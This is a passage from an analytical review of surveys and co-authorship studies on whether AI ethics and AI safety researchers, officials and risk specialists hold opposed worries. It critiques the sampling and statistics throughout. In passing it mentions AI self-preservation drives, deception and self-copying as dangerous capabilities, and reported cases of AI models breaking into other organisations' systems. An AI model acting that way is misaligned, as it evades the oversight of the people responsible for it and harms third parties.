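| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

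The safety researchers differed greatly from the other two groups on whether catastrophic risks are overstated and whether people can simply turn off a misbehaving AI. But all three groups agreed on average that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Industry staff were the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time, even less so than the safety researchers.

### A controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent

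To find beliefs that go together, Field then linked pairs of statements if their correlation was at least 0.25 and p was below 0.05. With 111 respondents, any correlation above about 0.19 has a p below 0.05, so in practice only the 0.25 threshold matters. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in an answer, so some of the links could be weak.

Field found two clusters of views. In the "AI as a controllable tool" cluster, people who think AIs will have no goals of their own also tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can turn AIs off. In the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expect self-preservation drives to emerge also tend to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People who want AGI soon lean towards the first cluster.

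The two clusters, which Field describes as distinct worldviews, are groups of statements rather than people, whereas Bao's 2022 analysis sorted the scientists themselves into types. Field's rule, taken literally, also links only statements that are positively correlated. "Risks are overstated" and "researchers should be concerned" are near opposites, so they should correlate negatively and not be linked. If Field had worded the second cluster the other way round ("researchers need not be concerned"), all five statements might well have formed one cluster. The same two clusters would appear if people were spread along a single scale from unconcerned to very concerned.

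Many people's answers also didn't match a single worldview. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% agreed with both. These answers are compatible, because someone can think a danger deserves attention and still find public talk about it exaggerated.

Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the safety literature. Only 21% of respondents knew a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different aims would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Respondents who were more familiar with it were less likely to think risks were overstated (r = −0.23). But people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it, so the scepticism could come first. Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of three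 warnings about technology or a neutral news story, and found no clear difference in how their views changed. Reading a short passage is much less informative than knowing a literature, but the result does not support the idea that information alone would change minds.

### The safety group was seven people

Field's figures suggest that the safety group was very small. The published shares of respondents by career (66.3% academics, 16.3% industry staff, 9.3% safety researchers) fit a total of 86 people, not 111, which implies eight safety researchers. The averages in the table instead fit seven safety researchers, since all nine of the group's averages are whole numbers divided by 7 (1.57, for example, is 11 divided by 7).

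The seven safety researchers and the academics differ by 1.7 points on whether risks are overstated, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than one point, even with so few safety researchers. The seven may not be typical of safety researchers, though, because most probably came through the same fellowship, and people who apply for a fellowship on AI risk already think the risk is serious.

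The bigger limitation is that none of the nine statements is about bias, jobs or misinformation. Field took them from objections that AI experts raised in 42 interviews about existential risk, so they cover only reasons for doubting that risk. The survey therefore shows a division over AGI, much like the one between believers and sceptics in the UCL data, but it could not have detected one between ethics and safety.

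When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, a few respondents brought up present harms. One wrote that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not an evil AI. Another thought the misconception was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI, when it could come from slowly accumulating harms such as fake news and inequality. The first answer sounds like the ethics camp. The second is hard to assign to either the ethics or the safety camp because it suggests that the harms the ethics camp worries about could lead to catastrophe.

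### What safety leaders were asked in 2026

A larger group of safety specialists answered a survey in February 2026, before a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety. The 59 who agreed to make their answers public gave a median probability of 25% that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power from any cause before 2100, and none gave less than 5%.

The survey also covered priorities, but its published results include no question about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The closest question was whether people working on existential risk should put more resources into preventing humans from using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59, 43 said more or much more. On average they wanted slightly fewer resources to go to preventing AI itself from taking over, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more.

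Concentrated power is an ethics concern by the definition used here, and Travis M.'s list of worries included authoritarian control. These leaders evidently care about it, though on a larger scale than most ethics researchers have in mind. But they were asked where extra resources should go, so someone could have answered "less" about AI takeover because it already gets plenty of money, rather than because they worry about it less.

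Even with a question on bias, this survey would have been a poor test of the two-camp claim, because people who worry about present harms and doubt that AGI is near are unlikely to attend a summit on existential risk. A sample in which everyone takes extinction seriously can't show whether people who dismiss it worry more about bias. An older survey has the same problem. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, apc and Schuett, 2021) covers a survey sent to 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and Schuett reports that 75 replied. Few of them were sceptics, and the questions covered only one side of the debate, since respondents were asked which existential scenarios they found most likely.

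### Nobody has surveyed ethics researchers about catastrophe

No published survey seems to have measured the views of AI ethics or fairness researchers, as a group, on catastrophe. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because the claim that one side dismisses the other's worries is mostly about these researchers. Bao's 2022 survey included some ethics researchers but had no question about catastrophe. AI Impacts asks about catastrophe, but its 2023 survey did not include the two main ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, as Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American.

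The closest substitute is *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 researchers who work on AI safety or ethics. It mainly covers whether they value research on human participants, but all of them also rated how imminent and how risky four scenarios were. The scenarios included human extinction and biased decisions, so the same people rated both a safety concern and an ethics concern.

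Respondents rated both extinction and biased decisions as high risks, and biased decisions as more imminent. Bo and colleagues grouped the respondents by type of work: 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers (who study AI together with the people and institutions around it), 25 governance researchers, and 10 people in philosophy and similar fields. They left the last group out of the comparisons because it was small. The other three groups rated severity similarly. The only clear difference was that governance researchers rated the scenarios as more imminent than the others did.

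If ethics researchers dismissed extinction, the sociotechnical group should have rated it lower than the technical group. But the groups don't match the two fields exactly, since a technical researcher can work on fairness and a sociotechnical one on loss of control. With groups of 26 and 32, the comparison would usually miss a gap smaller than about half a standard deviation. Most respondents also came through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the two fields together. Ethics researchers who think the safety field is a distraction are probably the least likely to attend.

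The main results compare disciplines, so they don't show whether the people who rated extinction high also rated biased decisions high. With 93 respondents, the survey could probably detect a correlation of 0.3 or more. Sending the same four scenarios to everyone who has published at FAccT and AIES would fill most of the gap in the evidence.

### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship records don't depend on survey responses. Roytburg and Miller built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers on safety or ethics, linking those who had written a paper together. Overall, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. The share was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety author and 68.2% for those involving an ethics author.

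These three figures fit together exactly if the calculation includes only two kinds of author, so it either leaves out the 51% of authors whom Roytburg and Miller labelled "mixed" or assigns each of them to one side. If two groups of about equal size chose co-authors at random, they would stay within their own field about half the time, so 83.1% should be compared with 50%. The separation is real, but weaker than 83.1% suggests on its own.

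Roytburg and Miller also counted the share of pairs of authors who can reach each other through a chain of co-authors:

| Links in the chain, at most | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

They emphasise that only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% if they assign the labels at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are that close. The network looks more like a fairly close-knit safety field and a scattered ethics field, with many paths between them, than like two separate communities.

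The result also depends on what counts as safety. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified papers from many of the same conferences using a narrower definition of safety that covers the alignment, understanding and security of highly capable AI. Silva's classification matched 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27.3% of their safety labels. Roytburg and Miller's definition includes work on making ordinary AI systems robust and explainable, so many of their safety authors may never have written about catastrophe.

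### Separate work and shared worries

Researchers choose co-authors mostly for practical reasons, such as a shared supervisor, method or grant. Heart and cancer specialists rarely write papers together, but that doesn't mean heart specialists dismiss cancer. Even if all AI ethics and safety researchers worried equally about bias and extinction, most would still write with people who use the same methods.

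Bo and colleagues found that the technical researchers in their sample collaborated across disciplines significantly less than the sociotechnical and governance researchers did, though the three groups gave similar ratings of severity. In 17 follow-up interviews, researchers mentioned unfamiliar methods, unsupportive advisers and not knowing whom to contact as obstacles to collaboration. One said that methods differ between the communities but the "mental structure is the same". Those who agreed to an interview were probably the most open to working across disciplines.

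Silva argues that the separation has a worse cause than practicality, because safety research leaves out harm to Black people. Of 2,182 safety papers, only 11.3% mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, and none names Black communities. The share of ethics papers that mention such harm is 77.8%. This is good evidence of what the field studies, but weaker evidence of what its researchers worry about. Only 28 of the safety papers are mainly about controlling AI, scheming by AI, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons, so judging researchers' worries by their topics would also suggest that they hardly worry about catastrophe.

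Silva also quotes leading figures. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Rolling Stone that digital intelligence replacing people was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". He ranked bias and discrimination lower but did not dismiss them. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute went further when asked about present dangers, saying that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". Listeners could reasonably conclude that he thinks bias can wait.

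Open hostility is rare in the papers themselves, and more of it comes from the ethics side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 1.48% of ethics papers (about 26) reject the safety field's framing outright, compared with 0.34% of safety papers (about 6) that reject the ethics field's. Among papers that mention the other field, the figures are 5.5% and 0.9%. This fits Häggström's remark that the complaints come mostly from the ethics side. However, a language model scored the papers, and when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked some themselves, their scores often differed from the model's at first. One argument in the confrontational ethics papers is that people who fear losing control of AI credit it with abilities that deployed systems often lack. That is a disagreement about what AI can do, like the one that divided Field's respondents, and a researcher can hold that view without thinking extinction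 would matter less than bias.

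## Officials, policy experts and risk specialists

Few researchers have surveyed the people who make policy, who were Calo's main worry. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025) knew of one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions, which was about uses such as autonomous vehicles and surgery. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 cover national security officials, foreign policy experts and specialists in AI risk. Their answers can't be pooled with each other or with those of local officials, because the groups know different things about AI and had different reasons to reply.

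### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz and colleagues worked with CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys random samples of local officials. In spring 2022, 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships completed the questionnaire, and 504 did so a year later. They said what effects they expected AI to have between 2025 and 2050. The table combines both years.

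| Expected effect of AI | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| More surveillance | 83% |
| More misinformation | 69% |
| Weaker data security | 64% |
| More political polarisation | 59% |
| A greater chance of great power war | 56% |
| Weaker US democracy | 53% |
| Fewer local jobs | 48% |

The questionnaire listed seventeen effects, but not extinction or loss of control. The closest was war between great powers, which could kill millions, though people rather than AI would start it. At least 39% of officials must have expected both more surveillance and a greater chance of war, but the correlation between the two answers could range from −0.40 to 0.51.

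Officials were surprisingly unsure how AI would affect bias and discrimination. On this question, 21% said they didn't know and 28% gave a neutral answer, so at most about half expected an increase. Officials were probably more likely to expect AI to raise the chance of great power war than to increase discrimination.

Officials with more education were more likely to expect surveillance to grow and less likely to expect a greater chance of war, but both effects were under 0.1 on a five-point scale, too small to suggest separate ethics and safety camps. Democrats and Republicans expected much the same harms, but Democrats more strongly supported most of the policies meant to address them. Judging officials' worries by their votes on regulation would therefore exaggerate how much the parties' worries differ. The policy questions don't separate ethics from safety, since one of the most popular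 policies, with 72% support, was regulation to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair".

Each official saw a random selection of the questions, so about 340 of the 1,028 should have answered both the one on discrimination and the one on great power war. That is easily enough to calculate the correlation between their answers, but Hatz and colleagues do not report it. They report the share giving each answer and how answers varied with traits such as party and education.

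These results are out of date. The second wave ran in May and June 2023, around the time of the extinction statement, and the share expecting AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative had risen from 35% to 55%. ChatGPT had also come out between the waves, so it is unclear which of the two made officials more pessimistic.

### National security officials in 2026

A newer survey included both a present harm and a loss of human control in the same list. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. About half of that group had served in the Defense Department, and 17% had been members of Congress or worked for it.

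Respondents ranked the three greatest threats that AI poses to national security. Adversaries misusing AI were in the top three for 72%, automated disinformation for 51%, and humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems for 39%, the same share as for security flaws in AI systems. These percentages don't show whether the people who chose disinformation and those who chose the loss of human agency were largely the same or entirely different.

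The same practitioners estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Their median answer was 33%, and 87% of them gave at least 10%. Therefore, at least 48% must have given loss of control a probability of at least 10% but did not include ceding agency in their top three. The Cybernews poll of researchers showed the same pattern.

These practitioners don't seem to equate losing control of AI with disaster. Only a quarter put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI before 2050 at 10% or more, so at least six in ten thought a loss of control fairly likely and a catastrophe much less likely. "Outside human control" could describe a program that runs unchecked for only a few hours. The figures are still striking because the survey closed before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

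The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks, and they acknowledge that the sample may over-represent people who care about AI risk. They promised confidentiality and published only totals, so outsiders can't check whether the people who ranked disinformation highly also feared losing control of AI.

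### Foreign policy experts and a list without loss of control

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed its members and those of a network of foreign policy institutes between 30 April and 16 June 2026. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Of the respondents who gave details about themselves, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older.

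Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, name labour market disruption, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture (AI firms gaining power over the bodies meant to oversee them) as top concerns. These are ethics concerns, but the result doesn't show that respondents worried less about loss of control, because the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, didn't list it alongside them. Respondents said where institutions' failure to keep up with AI was most likely to cause social or political instability, choosing one of four answers or writing in their own. The "top concerns" are three of those four answers, and the fourth was courts unable to deal with harms from AI.

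Loss of control has no rank in this survey. The closest item is in a different question, where respondents ranked four sources of military escalation, including autonomous weapons acting without adequate human control. Brandt and Segal mention loss of control of autonomous systems among the military risks that worry respondents, but they don't rank those risks or give percentages for the top concerns.

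CFR published individual answers, as points on a chart, for only two forecasts. One was how widely the ability to build the most advanced AI will have spread by 2035, on a scale from two or three actors to dozens. The experts split into two groups, with 46% on the concentrated side, 54% on the other, and only 10% near the middle. An average would have hidden this split and made it look as if the typical expert expected something in between. A similar slider on international governance produced a single cluster, so the slider format didn't create the split. If people worried about AI fall into separate camps, plotting each respondent's worry about bias against their worry about catastrophe would show them in the same way.

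### Twenty-four risks rated by specialists

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. The study, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, consulted 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to work on AI governance and risk.

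The 24 risks cover discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, overreliance on AI, social and environmental harm, and AI system failures, including AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's. For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that companies and governments make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after reading others' anonymous ratings and reasons.

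Under business as usual, these five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Severity, 1–5 | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with sensible efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentrated power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

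"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, which could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI's own misaligned goals. Experts apparently expect serious harm from false information too. Its average severity was within 0.05 points of that for dangerous capabilities, but it had a much lower chance of reaching the top level. Discrimination did not make the top five, though experts gave it more than a 5% chance of catastrophic harm even with sensible efforts to reduce it. Five risks stayed above 10% in that scenario, and three of them were ethics concerns: inequality and unemployment, environmental harm, and concentrated power.

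These averages don't all come from the same people. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and 100 claimed to know about discrimination, 120 about dangerous capabilities and 34 about environmental harm. If specialists think their own subject is the most serious, each risk was rated by people inclined to score it highly.

Another question avoids this problem because everyone saw the whole list and picked their top three concerns for the next five years. Random picking would have given each risk 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks got 26.8%, concentrated power 23.5%, large-scale disinformation 22.1%, and the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities 21.6% each. The panel as a whole therefore favours neither ethics nor safety, although two equal camps would produce this result as easily as 272 people who each worry about both.

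Saeri and colleagues say that all their data are public, so someone could find out which it is. On average, each expert claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 subjects. If expertise in discrimination and in dangerous capabilities were unrelated, about 44 people would have rated both, enough to detect a fairly strong correlation. The top-three picks would also help, because with 24 risks to choose from, the format forces an average correlation of only about −0.04 between any two, by the formula given earlier for rankings. First-round answers would be better to use, if the files contain them, because by the third round experts had spent weeks reading one another's reasons.

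### What the 10% figure means

The best-known result from Saeri and colleagues is that, for each of 18 risks taken separately, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm within five years was at least 10% if there are no further safeguards. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, misread this as a 10% chance of AI causing catastrophic harm overall. The researchers didn't ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe from any source, and the separate figures can't simply be added because one disaster could count under several headings. If the experts are consistent, though, that chance must be at least as high as the largest single figure, about a fifth.

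"Catastrophic" is also a broad term in this study. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would a financial loss of more than $100 billion, systemic oppression on a global scale or a worldwide breakdown of truth and trust. An expert could give false information a 13% chance of catastrophe without expecting it to kill anyone. So the 10% isn't comparable with the AI Impacts estimates for extinction, and an expert who gives a risk a high probability of catastrophe doesn't necessarily belong to the safety camp.

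### One panel, several kinds of harm

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys people for their forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. In a survey wave from 19 May to 10 June 2026, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts made forecasts about mass death, cybercrime and the spread of authoritarian government. Members of the public also took part, as did superforecasters, who have outstanding records at prediction.

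Many of the questions asked for two forecasts, one assuming slow AI progress and one assuming rapid progress, defined as AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical work by 2030.

| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

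The median expert expected little change in authoritarianism overall by 2040, but gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian if AI progress was rapid.

If individual experts reason as the medians suggest, those who become convinced that AI will progress quickly should raise their estimates of mass death, fraud and repression together. Differences in how fast people expect AI to improve would then make safety concerns correlate positively with some ethics concerns. This would fit the UCL finding that researchers who think AGI is inevitable more often named both existential risk and privacy. This explanation wouldn't obviously apply to bias, which can do harm without further AI progress.

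The published forecasts can't confirm this, because the median forecast on each question may come from a different expert. The institute must be able to link each respondent's answers, since it divided their probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. (The median share was about 67% with rapid AI progress and 30% with slow progress.) The institute could also correlate respondents' forecasts of catastrophe and cybercrime.

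The panel's forecasts can also be compared with the MIT experts' estimates. The median forecasting expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15% chance by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance by 2030, with the same financial threshold but a million deaths instead of 50. Some of the gap arises because the MIT figures are means, which a few very high answers pull up. The rest suggests that specialists in a risk rate it higher than a broader panel does.

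### Whether risk specialists can stand in for policymakers

Saeri and colleagues concede that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than other experts. About 5% of those who named their type of employer (12 people) worked in government. CFR's respondents were closer to policy, but only 16% of those who gave their sector worked for a national government or an international organisation. The local officials were a random sample of people in office, but most thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half felt they were not informed enough to make them.

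The national security practitioners are the best substitute, though some of the same people are involved in several of these projects. Tkeshelashvili is also a contributing author of the MIT study, and many of that study's authors sat on its expert panel. Two of the four people who wrote the national security report work at the Forecasting Research Institute. Agreement between the surveys is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the teams and respondents were unconnected.

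Recruiting people for their interest in risk also leaves out those who worry about neither bias nor catastrophe, which makes unrelated worries look opposed. A negative correlation in the MIT data would therefore be weak evidence about lawmakers, though this selection effect could not easily explain a positive one. CivicPulse's random sampling avoids the problem, and adding one question on loss of control to a third wave would show whether the officials who expect more discrimination also expect loss of control.
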